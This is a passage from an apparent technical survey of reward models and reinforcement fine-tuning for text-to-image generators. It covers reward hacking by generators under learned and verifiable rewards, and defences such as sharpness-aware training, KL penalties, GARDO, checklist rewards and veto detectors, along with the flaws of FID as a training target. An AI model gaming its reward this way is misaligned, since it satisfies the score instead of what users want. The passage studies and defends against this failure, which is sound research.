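These gains rest on one vision-language model's grades, with no human check, for pictures from a generator that another such model helped to train. Both models may overlook the same defects, such as impossible joints, which Parthasarathy and colleagues found that vision-language models often miss. The improvements were smaller on a second benchmark, which uses two fine-tuned judges. Adding ArtifactReward to HPS raised the perceptual score from 0.424 to 0.446, but adding it to HPS and the detector raised the score only from 0.448 to 0.449.

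### Hacking a reward that a program can check

Image generators can also hack verifiable rewards, which involve no model of human taste. He et al. trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to render text correctly, using Flow-GRPO without a KL penalty. After 600 steps, text accuracy had risen from 58% to 93%, but the pictures had become noisy, with blurred backgrounds.

Accuracy on GenEval's object test, another fixed check, also fell from 63% to 52%. The generator had become worse at drawing what the prompt asked for, so the decline was not just a matter of taste or of a preference model misjudging an unfamiliar style.

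Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, found that training on GenEval often produces pictures with the right objects but a simplified or missing background. GenEval gives no credit for a background, and a plain one probably makes the objects easier to detect. Hong and colleagues' detector run produced simple, object-centered scenes, which look like the same effect.

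Both results differ from LLaVA's mistake with the written numbers. LLaVA misjudged the pictures, whereas a text check can read every letter correctly and still reward an ugly picture. A more accurate text reader would fix LLaVA's kind of mistake, but fixing the other problem requires a reward for whatever the check leaves out.

Liang and colleagues tried this by adding HPS to GenEval. The pictures kept the right objects and gained richer scenes and more natural compositions. Hacking started later and was less severe, but it could still dominate after long enough training, so they recommend stopping training early. They also found that hacking is typically worse with verifiable rewards than with preference models. Preference models tend to fail by pushing every picture toward the same styles, colors and templates.

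### Following the reward's gradient

In all these experiments, training used only the score of each finished picture. Methods such as DRaFT and ReFL also use the score's gradient, which creates a second way to hack the reward.

A picture of 512 by 512 pixels with three color values each has 786,432 values, here on a scale from 0 to 1. If a reward model's score changes at a rate of 0.001 for each value, shifting every value by 0.001 in the direction given by the gradient raises the score by 786,432 × 0.001 × 0.001, or about 0.79. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, that increase corresponds to a prediction that 69% of people would prefer the altered picture, though nobody could tell it from the original. If each value instead moves up or down by 0.001 at random, the effects mostly cancel and the score typically changes by about 0.0009.

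Researchers call inputs altered in this way adversarial examples and have long known that they can fool image classifiers. A generator can't set each pixel freely, because the same weights produce all its pictures. But gradient-based training can still push those weights toward changes that raise the score without improving the pictures.

Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, argue that this happens where the reward is sharp, meaning that a small change to the picture can greatly lower the score. They define sharpness as

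sharpness = average of [r(x) − the lowest score within distance ρ of x]

where x is a picture, r(x) is its score and ρ is a small distance. Finding the exact minimum is expensive, so they take one step of length ρ in the direction that lowers the score fastest. For a small ρ, the drop is roughly ρ times the length of the gradient.

One study fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DRaFT, using HPSv2 as the reward, and measured the sharpness of the images throughout training. As sharpness rose, scores from two held-out reward models tended to fall, with correlations of −0.80 for PickScore and −0.67 for ImageReward. This is weak evidence that sharpness caused the decline, because anything else that grew steadily during training would show a similar correlation.

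Kim and Sim's method, RSA-FT, gives a more direct test without retraining the reward model. At each training step, it shifts the generator's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the reward, then does the same to the finished picture. It calculates the gradient with both shifts applied and uses it to update the original weights. This approximates training on the worst score in a small neighborhood instead of the score at one point. A picture that scores 0.35 but has a close neighbor at 0.25 then counts for less than one that scores 0.32 with no neighbor below 0.31.

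The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the HPDv2 test prompts. AlignProp, another gradient method, passes the gradient back through a random number of denoising steps.

| Training method | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.07 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.03 |
| AlignProp with RSA-FT | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.53 |
| ReFL | 34.95 | 21.96 | 0.79 |
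| ReFL with RSA-FT | 35.81 | 22.13 | 0.90 |

With AlignProp alone, HPSv2.1 rises while PickScore falls, which is a mild form of hacking. Adding RSA-FT reverses the fall but also raises HPSv2.1 by seven points, which is surprising for a method meant to stop training from exploiting that score. AlignProp may have been unstable in this setup, and RSA-FT may have made the optimization work better. ReFL alone improves all three scores, so using the reward's gradient doesn't always lead to visible hacking.

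RSA-FT helps less with newer generators. On Stable Diffusion 3, ReFL lowered PickScore from 22.40 to 22.37, and adding RSA-FT raised it to 22.41. Kim and Sim also report some results inconsistently, giving ImageReward scores of both 0.90 and 0.93 for ReFL with RSA-FT, and both 1.45 and 0.90 for another method, DRTune.

RSA-FT also does not reliably keep a generator closer to its starting point. With RSA-FT, the Fréchet distance between the original generator's pictures and the trained one's fell from 76 to 49 for ReFL but rose from 89 to 93 for DRTune. Kim and Sim also ran a study with 17 human raters, which they treat as supporting evidence because it was too small for firm conclusions.

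### Whether policy-gradient training is safer

Policy-gradient methods such as DDPO and Flow-GRPO make high-scoring images more likely without using the reward's gradient. According to Hong and colleagues, Yinan Zhang and colleagues hypothesized in 2024 that these methods are less prone to reward hacking as a result. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* warns that optimizing an imperfect reward model directly can be risky.

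The hypothesis is plausible for adversarial changes to pixels, which random sampling would seldom find. But the written numbers, oversaturated colors and missing backgrounds all appeared without access to the reward's gradient. Sampling can easily produce a slightly more colorful or emptier picture, and training then makes such pictures more common.

In *Explore or Converge?*, Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared several methods at the same level of reward, which is fairer than comparing them after the same number of steps. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 until its LAION aesthetic score rose from 5.5 to about 6.0, then checked 12 other metrics. For ten of these, they also report the score before fine-tuning, and DDPO made all ten worse. So did DPOK, a policy-gradient method with a KL penalty, though most of the declines were smaller. PickScore fell from 21.29 to 20.99 with DDPO and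 to 21.12 with DPOK.

The method that Yan and colleagues propose did much less damage at a similar aesthetic score, and PickScore rose to 21.56. It rewards early denoising steps for moving away from the noise and middle steps for the preference score, and gives late steps more reward for staying close to what the original generator would draw. The amount of hacking at a given reward apparently depends on more than whether training uses the reward's gradient. But the comparison doesn't show whether training with that gradient is safer than training without it, because none of the methods passes it into the generator.

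Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, used both kinds of training with one reward model, DiNa-LRM. They built it from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and trained it on about 800,000 preference pairs from HPDv3. DiNa-LRM adds some noise to a picture in the generator's compressed space and scores it there, without using its pixels. This cut peak memory use in a ReFL training step by 51% compared with HPSv3. DiNa-LRM was nearly as accurate as HPSv3 on the HPDv3 test (75.0% versus 76.0%) but less accurate on ImageReward's test (60.3% versus 67.0%).

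Noise hides details that people used when they voted, so DiNa-LRM treats a vote as less certain when it adds more noise. It predicts the probability that people prefer A to B as

P(A beats B) = Φ((r(A) − r(B)) / √(2v)), with v = 2t² + 0.01

where t is the noise level and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which plays the same role as the logistic function in the Bradley–Terry model. A score gap of 0.5 predicts near-certain agreement without noise, but only a 73% preference at t = 0.4, the level that Liu and colleagues use for scoring.

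With ReFL, which uses the reward's gradient, the held-out PickScore rose with the reward over 150 steps. With a fast version of Flow-GRPO, the two also rose together at first, but PickScore later stalled or declined. By step 780, the generator had started sometimes adding people the prompt didn't mention, and drifting toward anime or illustration when the prompt didn't specify a realistic style.

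Liu and colleagues noticed that the reward model tended to give higher scores to pictures with people. Training can turn this average preference into a visible change in the output, as with attractive faces. Liu and colleagues also warn that scoring in the compressed space may miss some defects that appear in the pixels.

The two runs show that a short run can look healthy under either method, and that avoiding the reward's gradient doesn't prevent hacking later. They don't show that gradient-based training is safer, because their lengths were very different. The best-supported advantage of policy-gradient training is that it usually raises the reward more slowly, which gives developers more time to stop the run.

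### What a KL penalty buys and costs

In the Flow-GRPO experiments, a KL penalty preserved most of the image quality without lowering the final GenEval accuracy. Liang and colleagues, however, found that the penalty mainly delayed reward hacking. When they compared generators that had reached similar rewards, those trained with the penalty showed much the same hacking as those trained without it.

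These findings conflict, but they rest on different evidence. The Flow-GRPO result comes from DeQA's quality scores, while Liang and colleagues describe what the pictures looked like. A sharp picture of an object in front of an empty background could still score well on quality, so the penalty may prevent blur and noise without preserving the rest of the scene.

He et al. measured the harm. The next table compares training on the text check for 600 steps and on GenEval for 2,000. HPSv3 is a metric not used in training, and variety is the average difference between the features of images made for the same prompt.

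| Method | Text accuracy | HPSv3 | Variety | GenEval accuracy | HPSv3 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no training | 58% | 9.70 | 21.8 | 63% | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| no penalty | 92% | 8.32 | 19.4 | 94% | 6.91 | 15.9 |
| penalty on every picture | 86% | 9.89 | 21.3 | 81% | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO | 92% | 9.75 | 21.6 | 95% | 9.27 | 25.0 |

An ordinary penalty kept the HPSv3 score above its starting value and preserved nearly all the variety in the images, but text accuracy was 6 points lower and the GenEval score 13 points lower than without the penalty. Part of the gap is due to slower training, since the Flow-GRPO experiments eventually reached 95% on GenEval with a penalty.

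The "no penalty" row also omits Flow-GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which magnifies tiny differences in reward. Omitting the division helped only a little. With it, the HPSv3 score was 8.11 after training on text and 6.73 after training on GenEval.

GARDO, He and colleagues' method, penalizes only the tenth or so of each batch with the most uncertain rewards. For each picture, it calculates

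uncertainty = share of the batch it beats on the training reward − average share it beats on two other scorers

The other scorers are the LAION predictor and ImageReward. Suppose a picture beats 95% of the batch on text accuracy, but only 20% on the LAION predictor and 30% on ImageReward, an average of 25%. Its uncertainty is 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70, which suggests the text is correct but the picture is poor.

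GARDO also updates the reference version from which the penalty measures the generator's distance. The current generator becomes the new reference when it has moved far enough from the old one, or after a set number of steps. Without these updates, the penalty would keep growing as the generator improved, until it outweighed the reward.

A third change encourages variety. GARDO measures how far each picture is from the most similar one in its group, using features from the image encoder DINOv3. If a picture's reward is above average, GARDO multiplies its grade by that distance. Pictures with below-average rewards don't get this adjustment, so the generator can't gain from making pictures that are unusual but bad. Without this change, variety after training on GenEval was 20.0 instead of 25.0.

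GARDO roughly matched the accuracy of training without a penalty while losing much less on HPSv3. But the HPSv3 score was still below its starting value after training on GenEval. In the text training, it fell from 9.75 to 9.51 when He and colleagues extended the run from 600 to 1,400 steps.

A strong penalty can limit what a generator learns. In a counting test, He and colleagues trained generators on prompts for one to nine objects, then asked for ten. The untrained generator got the number right 1% of the time. Accuracy rose to 9% after training with a strong penalty, 28% after training without one, and 38% with GARDO. For eleven objects, the three training methods reached 7%, 15% and 18%, respectively.

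GARDO's selective penalty works only when the scorers disagree. The LAION predictor favored the flawed picture in more than half of the 202 artifact pairs, and ImageReward did so in 62. A picture with perfect lettering and an extra arm could therefore score well on all three measures and escape the penalty. Each update to the reference also lets the generator move further from its original version, so unpenalized defects can build up. GARDO also needs extra scorers to judge every training picture, and He and colleagues leave open whether the method would scale to video generators, which already need far more computing power.

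## Combining rewards to improve FLUX.2 and Ideogram 4

Most of the hacking experiments above used small generators and measured success with automated scores. Arena, a company that runs public leaderboards of AI models, trained much stronger generators and had the public vote on the results. Visitors to its image leaderboard enter a prompt, see one picture from each of two unnamed generators and pick the better picture.

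In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained two open generators, FLUX.2 [dev] from Black Forest Labs (32 billion parameters) and Ideogram 4 (9.3 billion). They combined a reward model fitted to votes with rubric rewards, which are based on a judge's yes-or-no answers to written questions. FLUX.2's leaderboard rating rose by 69 Elo points. This is the best evidence so far that careful reward design can improve a generator that is already good.

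### A reward model trained on Arena's votes

Arena's reward model learned from about five million votes on more than 100 generators, cast between April 2025 and June 2026. It combines the vision-language model Qwen3.6-27B with a linear formula that turns Qwen's features into a single Bradley–Terry score. During training, each picture's colors and brightness were slightly changed and faint noise was added, to make the score less sensitive to such details.

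To measure the effect of data size, Ban, Hsu and colleagues saved the reward model at several points in its training and used each version to train FLUX.2. The recipe was otherwise the same each time and included the checklists described below. Gemini 3.5 Flash then compared each trained model's pictures with the original FLUX.2's for 1,000 prompts from Arena users. It judged each pair in both orders, and a split verdict counted as half a win, so a 50% win rate means no improvement.

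| Votes used to train the reward model | Win rate over the original FLUX.2 |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 53.7% |
| 100,000 | 60.7% |
| 500,000 | 61.1% |
| about 5.6 million | 64.2% |

The 95% interval for the last figure runs from 61.7% to 66.6%. The two middle results are therefore indistinguishable, and the final gain of three points is suggestive but not certain. The first row probably understates what a model can learn from 10,000 votes, because the software used each vote once and updated the model after every thousand or so, which gave that version only about ten updates.

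With PickScore, which was trained on fewer than 600,000 choices between much older pictures, the same recipe reached 58.1%. But a second judge, GPT-5.4, reversed the order, giving the PickScore version 61.1% and the Arena version 56.1%, so it is unclear how much the extra votes helped.

Prompt quality also mattered. A generator trained on 100,000 unfiltered prompts scored 3.6 points lower than one trained on 10,000 that a language model had screened for clear, detailed descriptions.

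### Training on finished pictures

Both generators were trained with DiffusionNFT (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025). It needs only each finished picture and its reward, whereas Flow-GRPO also needs a record of the denoising steps that led to the picture. DiffusionNFT converts the reward into a weight w between 0 and 1.

The software blends the finished picture with fresh noise, as in ordinary flow-matching training, so it knows the correct direction from picture to noise. With the settings that Ban, Hsu and colleagues chose, the loss is

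loss = w × (new − target)² + (1 − w) × (2 × old − new − target)²

Here "target" is the correct direction, "old" is the prediction of the generator that made the picture, and "new" is the prediction of the generator in training. For a single picture, the loss is smallest when

new = old + (2w − 1) × (target − old)

A picture with w = 0.6 pulls the prediction a fifth of the way toward the target, and one with w = 0.4 pushes it equally far away. A weight of 0.5 has no effect. Zheng and colleagues found that rewards collapsed almost immediately without the push away from poor pictures.

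DiffusionNFT reached 98% on GenEval in about 1,000 steps, while Flow-GRPO took more than 5,000 to reach 95%. But faster training doesn't fix a poor reward. Zheng and colleagues combined PickScore, HPSv2.1 and CLIPScore with checks on objects and text. The combination improved Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on all eight scores they tracked, including three held-out ones. When Ban, Hsu and colleagues used a similar mix on FLUX.2, the trained generator won only 29.0% of comparisons with the original. FLUX.2 was much better to begin with, so imitating images that older scorers rate highly could lower its quality more.

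### Why preference alone failed

Training on a single preference model didn't clearly improve either generator. FLUX.2 won 50.7% of comparisons with its original version after training on the Arena reward model, and 46.1% after training on PickScore. Ideogram 4 won only 26.6% and 33.4% respectively, even though its training also rewarded correct lettering.

As FLUX.2's training continued, the preference reward kept rising, but the quality of the pictures soon leveled off and then declined. The trained generators followed prompts less well than the original, and this got worse over time. With the Arena reward model, the pictures remained at least as attractive as the original's. A single score can rise when pictures become more attractive but follow the prompt less well. If better lighting raises the score by 0.5 and a missing object lowers it by 0.2, making both changes raises it by 0.3.

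*DyCoRM* (Qian, Jia and colleagues, 2026) measured this weakness using pictures that people had compared both overall and on specific criteria. PickScore matched people's overall preference 65.9% of the time, but their preference on a single criterion only 49.0%. For ImageReward, the figures were 67.2% and 50.3%.

Adding more preference models doesn't solve the problem. *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie et al., 2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore, HPSv3, ImageReward and UnifiedReward together. Gemini 3 Flash chose the trained model's images over the original's only 38.2% of the time.

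Human votes support this verdict. People compared each of these two generators with a third, which beat the one trained on four rewards 70.2% of the time and the original 55.9% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this implies that the four-reward generator would beat the original about 35% of the time. Ban, Xie and colleagues think the four reward models share a bias toward aesthetics, and that adding them together amplifies it.

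### Checklists for what to include and leave out

The third generator in that comparison was trained with two rewards, PickScore and a faithfulness checklist. Before training, Gemini 3 Pro splits each prompt into an average of about 18 yes-or-no questions. A VLM judge answers them for each generated image, and the checklist reward is the share of "yes" answers.

One prompt in the later FLUX.2 study is for a coloring-book page with a mandala made of moons, tiny skulls, cassettes and keys. Three of its 16 questions are whether there are any skulls, whether they are tiny, and whether they are part of the mandala. If there are no skulls, the other two questions automatically count as "no", so a picture that gets everything else right scores 13/16, or 0.81. Without this rule, the judge might answer "yes" to a question about skulls that aren't there. In an experiment by Ban, Xie and colleagues,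 a generator trained without the rule won 45.8% of comparisons against one trained with it.

The judge model also makes mistakes. Qwen3.5-27B agreed with a human annotator on 91.9% of 1,810 questions, which implies one or two wrong answers per picture. For FLUX.2, Ban, Hsu and colleagues used the newer Qwen3.6-27B, but no one checked whether the questions themselves were sound.

A checklist alone is also a poor reward. FLUX.2 won 36.6% of comparisons after training on faithfulness alone, because its pictures lost detail and sometimes the requested style. Adding the Arena reward model raised the win rate to 58.9%, but the generator also began to add unwanted objects. One prompt asked for children's toys that appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, but the generator put a solid wooden horse on the table. Ban, Hsu and colleagues suggest that such additions make the requested content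 easier for the judge to recognize.

They therefore added a constraint checklist, which covers what a picture should leave out. Its questions include whether the background is plain and whether the picture is free of prominent objects the prompt didn't request.

Applying this checklist to every prompt stripped harmless background detail from the images. Such detail is fine for a prompt like "cat in red moccasins", which leaves the setting open, but not for a pixel-art spaceship "with no background". Gemini 3.1 Pro labeled each prompt strict, neutral or open, and the constraint reward applied only to the 3,140 strict prompts out of about 10,000. Limiting the reward to strict prompts raised the win rate from 60.5% to 64.2% with the Arena reward model and from 52.0% to 58.1% with PickScore. Two of the researchers labeled 400 prompts and agreed with Gemini 89.5% of the time on whether a prompt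 was strict.

For each of these rewards, the software subtracts the batch average and divides by the standard deviation, so that the reward with the widest range doesn't dominate. It then adds the results with equal weight. If no constraint applies, a picture one standard deviation above average on preference and half a standard deviation below on faithfulness gets a total of +0.5.

### Two exploits and a veto

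Ban, Hsu and colleagues examined 205 failures of the FLUX.2 generator trained on these three rewards and found two recurring exploits. The generator produced garbled or unrequested text, such as meaningless letters on a napkin, and it drifted toward photorealism even when the prompt named a storybook illustrator's style.

They wrote a detector question for each exploit. The judge checks every picture for garbled text. For prompts that require a non-photographic style, it also compares the picture with one that the original FLUX.2 made for the same prompt, and decides which looks more like a photograph. When a detector finds an exploit, it vetoes the preference reward:

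safeguarded reward = z − v × max(z, 0)

Here z is the standardized preference reward, and v is 1 if a detector finds an exploit and 0 otherwise. A picture with garbled text and a preference reward of +1.5 gets 1.5 − 1.5 = 0. If its reward is −0.5, the maximum is 0 and the reward stays at −0.5. The veto doesn't affect the two checklist rewards, so the picture can still be rewarded for following the prompt.

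An alternative to the veto is to treat a clean result from the detectors as another reward and add it to the rest. FLUX.2 won 52.6% of comparisons when trained this way and 63.5% when trained with the veto. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the win rates were 47.3% and 56.7%. The veto also did better under both judges when PickScore replaced the Arena reward model.

Ban, Hsu and colleagues argue that adding a reward gives the generator a new target to exploit. Suppose one picture in five contains garbled text and the software standardizes the detector's result like the other rewards. Each clean picture then gets +0.5 and each flagged one gets −2. A dull but clean picture with a preference reward of −0.4 therefore ends up with a positive total. The generator can collect this bonus, which the veto does not give, by avoiding text altogether.

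The detectors also have to apply only to the right prompts. When Ban, Hsu and colleagues removed that restriction, the win rate with the Arena reward model fell from 63.5% to 55.9%.

### Averaging two trained generators

The veto beat the added reward, but it didn't beat training without any detectors. The table shows win rates over the original FLUX.2, using Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, with results from GPT-5.4 in parentheses.

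| Rewards used in training | With the Arena reward model | With PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| preference only | 50.7% (41.7%) | 46.1% (51.7%) |
| preference and faithfulness | 58.9% (55.7%) | 57.7% (53.7%) |
| the same, plus gated constraints | 64.2% (56.1%) | 58.1% (61.1%) |
| the same, plus vetoes | 63.5% (56.7%) | 57.1% (58.5%) |
| average of the last two generators | 66.0% (57.2%) | 62.6% (62.3%) |

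The generators trained with and without vetoes failed on mostly different prompts. With the Arena reward model, the one without vetoes clearly lost to the original on 204 prompts and the one with vetoes on 234, but both clearly lost on only 92 of the same prompts. Ban, Hsu and colleagues therefore combined the two generators. Each training run had left FLUX.2's original weights unchanged and learned adjustments to add to them. The final generator adds half of each run's adjustments to the original weights, which requires no further training.

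The combined generator has the highest win rate in every column of the table, although most of its leads are within the margin of error. Averaging two versions saved during the same run helped less, reaching 64.4% with the Arena reward model and 56.1% with PickScore. This suggests the differences between the two recipes matter.

Averaging might also help by keeping the generator closer to the original. If two sets of adjustments are equally large but unrelated, their average is about 71% as large as either. Scaling down one run's adjustments by the same amount would test this explanation, but Ban, Hsu and colleagues don't report doing so.

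### The result on the live leaderboard

Ban, Hsu and colleagues entered the trained generators in Arena's leaderboard, where people compared them with other models without knowing which was which.

| Generator | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| FLUX.2, original | 1132.8 ± 14 |
| FLUX.2, trained without vetoes | 1190.3 |
| FLUX.2, average of two trained generators | 1202.1 ± 13 |
| Ideogram 4, original | 1204 ± 4 |
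| Ideogram 4, trained without vetoes | 1223.5 ± 13 |

FLUX.2 gained 69 points when judged by people rather than a model, which means people should prefer the trained generator to the original about 60% of the time. If the margins are independent 95% intervals, the range is roughly 57% to 62%, which is a clear improvement.

Most of the improvement came before the vetoes and averaging were added. Together they added 12 points, less than the margin of error. The live votes therefore support combining preference and checklists much more strongly than they support the protection against reward hacking.

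Training raised Ideogram 4's rating by 19.5 points, which means it would beat the original model about 53% of the time. That put it ahead of every other open model on the leaderboard in September 2026, but well behind the best closed one. In Arena (2026), the leaderboard as of June 5, the top model, from OpenAI, was rated 1385. At that rating, it would beat the trained Ideogram 4 about 72% of the time.

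### How far the evidence reaches

Ban, Hsu and colleagues report one training run for each recipe, so their intervals show how much results could change with different test prompts but not with a second training run. They also chose the best of five saved versions of each generator using the same 1,000 prompts as in their reported results, which inflates the win rates somewhat.

Ban, Hsu and colleagues partly addressed this by testing the chosen versions on 791 prompts from Multimodal RewardBench 2. The final FLUX.2 generator won 60.1% of these comparisons. But adding gated constraints to preference and faithfulness raised the win rate only from 55.6% to 56.3%. They suggest that these prompts are simpler and leave less room for improvement.

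Model judges made nearly all the comparisons between recipes, and their results sometimes conflicted on whether a generator had improved. After Ideogram 4 trained on preference and faithfulness with the Arena reward model, its win rate was 40.1% with Gemini as the judge and 57.9% with GPT-5.4. The full Ideogram recipe won more than half the comparisons with both judges, at 55.3% and 62.3% respectively.

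The detectors cover only exploits the researchers had already seen. Neither checks for duplicated limbs, for example, which were common in Hong and colleagues' experiments. Training also lasted only 150 updates, whereas one of Hong and colleagues' runs began to collapse after step 1,200. Stopping early may therefore have prevented some hacking, and a longer run could produce exploits that neither detector catches.

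Arena also supplied the votes, the training prompts and the leaderboard, and all six authors are affiliated with the company. The Next Web (2026) reports that Arena makes its money by selling performance analytics drawn from its users to AI developers and other businesses. There is no sign that the company favored its own entries. But a generator trained on the votes of Arena's users may suit them better than it suits other people, and any bias in those votes, such as a preference for attractive faces, would raise its rating.

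Ratings can differ considerably between leaderboards. On Arena, the original Ideogram 4 leads the original FLUX.2 by about 71 points, which would mean winning 60% of comparisons. On Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, it leads by 11 points, which would mean winning 52%. FLUX.2's gain from training might likewise be smaller with a different group of voters.

### Learning the questions from votes

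The questions in Arena's checklists come from a language model's reading of each prompt, not from votes. AutoRubric-T2I, by Kao and colleagues, instead learns one set of rules for all prompts from 256 preference pairs. Gemini 3 Flash receives each pair along with the human choice, explains the choice and turns the explanation into general rules. A VLM judge then estimates the probability p that each picture satisfies each rule, and the software fits a weight for every rule:

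P(A beats B) = σ(sum of weight × (p(A) − p(B)))

This is the Bradley–Terry model with a score that is a weighted sum of named rules. If a rule about correct structure has a weight of 2, and the judge gives picture A a 0.9 probability of satisfying it and picture B 0.4, the rule adds 1.0 to A's lead. A penalty on large weights removes redundant rules, and the method keeps the 20 with the largest positive weights. Gemini then writes new rules to explain the pairs that the current ones rank incorrectly, and the process repeats for ten rounds.

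The learned rules raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B on Multimodal RewardBench 2 from 58.0% to 62.5% when it graded pictures one at a time. Using the rules as a training reward for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium raised that model's score on TIIF, a test of following instructions, from 65.3% to 71.6%, compared with 68.8% when HPSv3 was the reward. On a second benchmark, UniGenBench++, the rules raised its score from 61.0% to 62.7%, while HPSv3 lowered it to 58.8%.

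Kao and colleagues also asked 30 people to choose among pictures from four versions of the generator for each of 20 prompts. The participants chose the AutoRubric-T2I version 44.8% of the time, against 25% for guessing. The published interval of 40.7% to 48.9% is too narrow because it treats all 600 choices as independent, though they came from only 20 prompts.

AutoRubric-T2I needs far fewer votes than Arena's reward model, but scoring one picture takes 20 calls to the judge. Neither study compares the two approaches directly. The closest evidence comes from Ban, Xie and colleagues, who replaced parts of their own recipe. A generator trained with 15 general questions won 46.6% of comparisons with one trained on questions written for each prompt. When a checklist about aesthetics replaced PickScore, the win rate was 48.3%, and training took about ten times as much computation. Those questions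 weren't learned from votes, so AutoRubric-T2I's might do better. The results still give some reason to use votes to judge a picture's looks and prompt-specific questions to judge its content.

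## Fréchet Inception Distance as a training target

All the rewards described so far score one picture at a time. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares a set of generated pictures with a set of real ones, and it needs no human votes. For most of its history, researchers used it to test finished generators. In 2026, several groups found practical ways to train generators on it. Their results are evidence on whether reward modeling for images lags because a standard metric exists only for whole sets of pictures.

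### What the distance compares

*GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) introduced FID to evaluate GANs, generators trained to fool a second network that is trained to tell their pictures from real ones. The best-known metric at the time was the Inception Score, which runs generated pictures through Inception, a network trained to sort photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a large labeled collection. The score is high if each picture clearly belongs to one category and the pictures together cover many categories. Because the Inception Score doesn't compare generated pictures with real ones, Heusel and colleagues designed FID to measure how closely generated data match real data.

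FID takes 2,048 features from Inception for every picture. For each collection, it calculates the mean μ of these features and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and how each pair varies together. The distance is

FID = ‖μ(real) − μ(gen)‖² + Tr(Σ(real) + Σ(gen) − 2(Σ(real) Σ(gen))^½)

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Lower is better. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, explain it as a transport cost. If both sets of features followed normal distributions, FID would be the average squared distance that points have to travel under the cheapest plan for turning one distribution into the other. With a single feature, the formula shrinks to

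FID = (difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)²

The versions for video (FVD) and audio (FAD) use the same formula with other encoders.

Heusel and colleagues tested FID by damaging pictures. FID rose steadily as they added more noise, blur, black rectangles or swirls, and as they mixed ImageNet pictures into a collection of celebrity faces. This is good evidence that ordinary damage raises FID. For a training target, a low FID must also rule out damage, which these tests can't show.

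### A distance of zero between different data

Suppose the real data have one feature, which follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A generator produces −1 half the time and +1 the other half. Its mean is 0, and since every value lies exactly 1 away from the mean, its standard deviation is 1. The distance is 0² + 0² = 0, a perfect score.

Yet the two are very different. The generator never produces a value near 0, where real values are most common, and fewer than 10% of real values lie within 0.1 of −1 or +1. A second generator that draws from a normal distribution with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 1 would be nearly perfect but would score worse, with a distance of 0.01. Training on FID would therefore correct the second generator but not the first.

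*What FID Hides* (Chen, 2026) proves that every distribution with some spread is at Fréchet distance zero from some other distribution. The problem also appears with real Inception features. Two sets of 2,500 real pictures had an FID of 19.5, while a set of artificial features in two clusters, adjusted to match the mean and covariance of the real ones, scored 0.003.

### An old encoder and small samples

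FID also depends on Inception, a fixed encoder from the mid-2010s. Like CLIP's features, Inception's can leave out details that didn't matter for its training task, and they don't change as generators improve and their faults become subtler. *TRIG* (2026) cites earlier work showing that the score also changes with how software resizes and compresses images.

A newer encoder wouldn't fix every problem with FID, because FID measures resemblance to a particular reference collection. Lee and Kim generated pictures from COCO captions with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and compared them with COCO's photographs. Raising the number of denoising steps from 15 to 50 improved the average ImageReward score but made FID worse. They split the distance into contributions from separate directions in feature space, which add up to the total, and found that one direction accounted for two thirds of the increase. That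 direction runs from cluttered scenes to simple pictures of a single subject, and the extra steps moved the generated pictures further toward the simple end, away from COCO's busier photographs. When Lee and Kim repeated the analysis of the 50-step pictures with DINOv2, a newer encoder, simplicity of composition again made the largest contribution. FID can therefore get worse because the pictures show different things, even as each picture gets better.

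The third weakness is that FID is unreliable on small samples. The covariance matrix of 2,048 features has about 2.1 million distinct entries, and a small collection gives poor estimates of them. These errors bias the distance upward. In Chen's experiments, two sets of real pictures had an FID of 24.3 with 2,000 pictures in each and 1.99 with 25,000. *TRIG* adds that the bias differs between generators, as Min Jin Chong and David Forsyth showed in 2020, so comparisons may be unfair even at equal sample sizes. Researchers usually generate 50,000 pictures to compute FID.

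In 2024, Sadeep Jayasumana and colleagues proposed a replacement called CMMD, which *M3-Score* (2026) describes. It uses CLIP features and a measure called maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = average similarity within the real set + average similarity within the generated set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

The similarity of two pictures is 1 if their features are identical and falls toward 0 as the features move apart. In the one-feature example, with e^(−(x − y)²/2) as the similarity, the result is 0.577 + 0.568 − 2 × 0.551, or about 0.04. Unlike FID, this measure detects the difference. It assumes nothing about the shape of the data, and its estimates are unbiased even for small samples. Jayasumana and colleagues also found that some distortions improved FID, while CMMD behaved consistently.

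CMMD still relies on a fixed encoder, CLIP, which has gaps of its own. *CADMA* (2026) points out that FID and CMMD both combine fidelity and diversity in one number, so a better score doesn't show whether fidelity or diversity improved. According to the same paper, FID is still the dominant benchmark.

### A reward for one image

FID can't directly provide the separate score for each image that Flow-GRPO needs. It relies on the covariance of image features across a collection, which can't be estimated from a single image. An image's value to a collection also depends on the other images in it, so a tenth picture of the same dog adds less than the first.

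Erbach, Narnhofer and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Generate in the Right Order*, get around this with a reward called FIDgrad. They imagine replacing a tiny share ε of the generated collection with copies of one picture, and calculate how fast FID would change:

reward = −(rate of change of FID as ε rises from 0)

A picture that would lower FID gets a positive reward. With one feature and both means at zero, the full formula reduces to

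reward = (σ(real)/σ(gen) − 1) × (z² − σ(gen)²)

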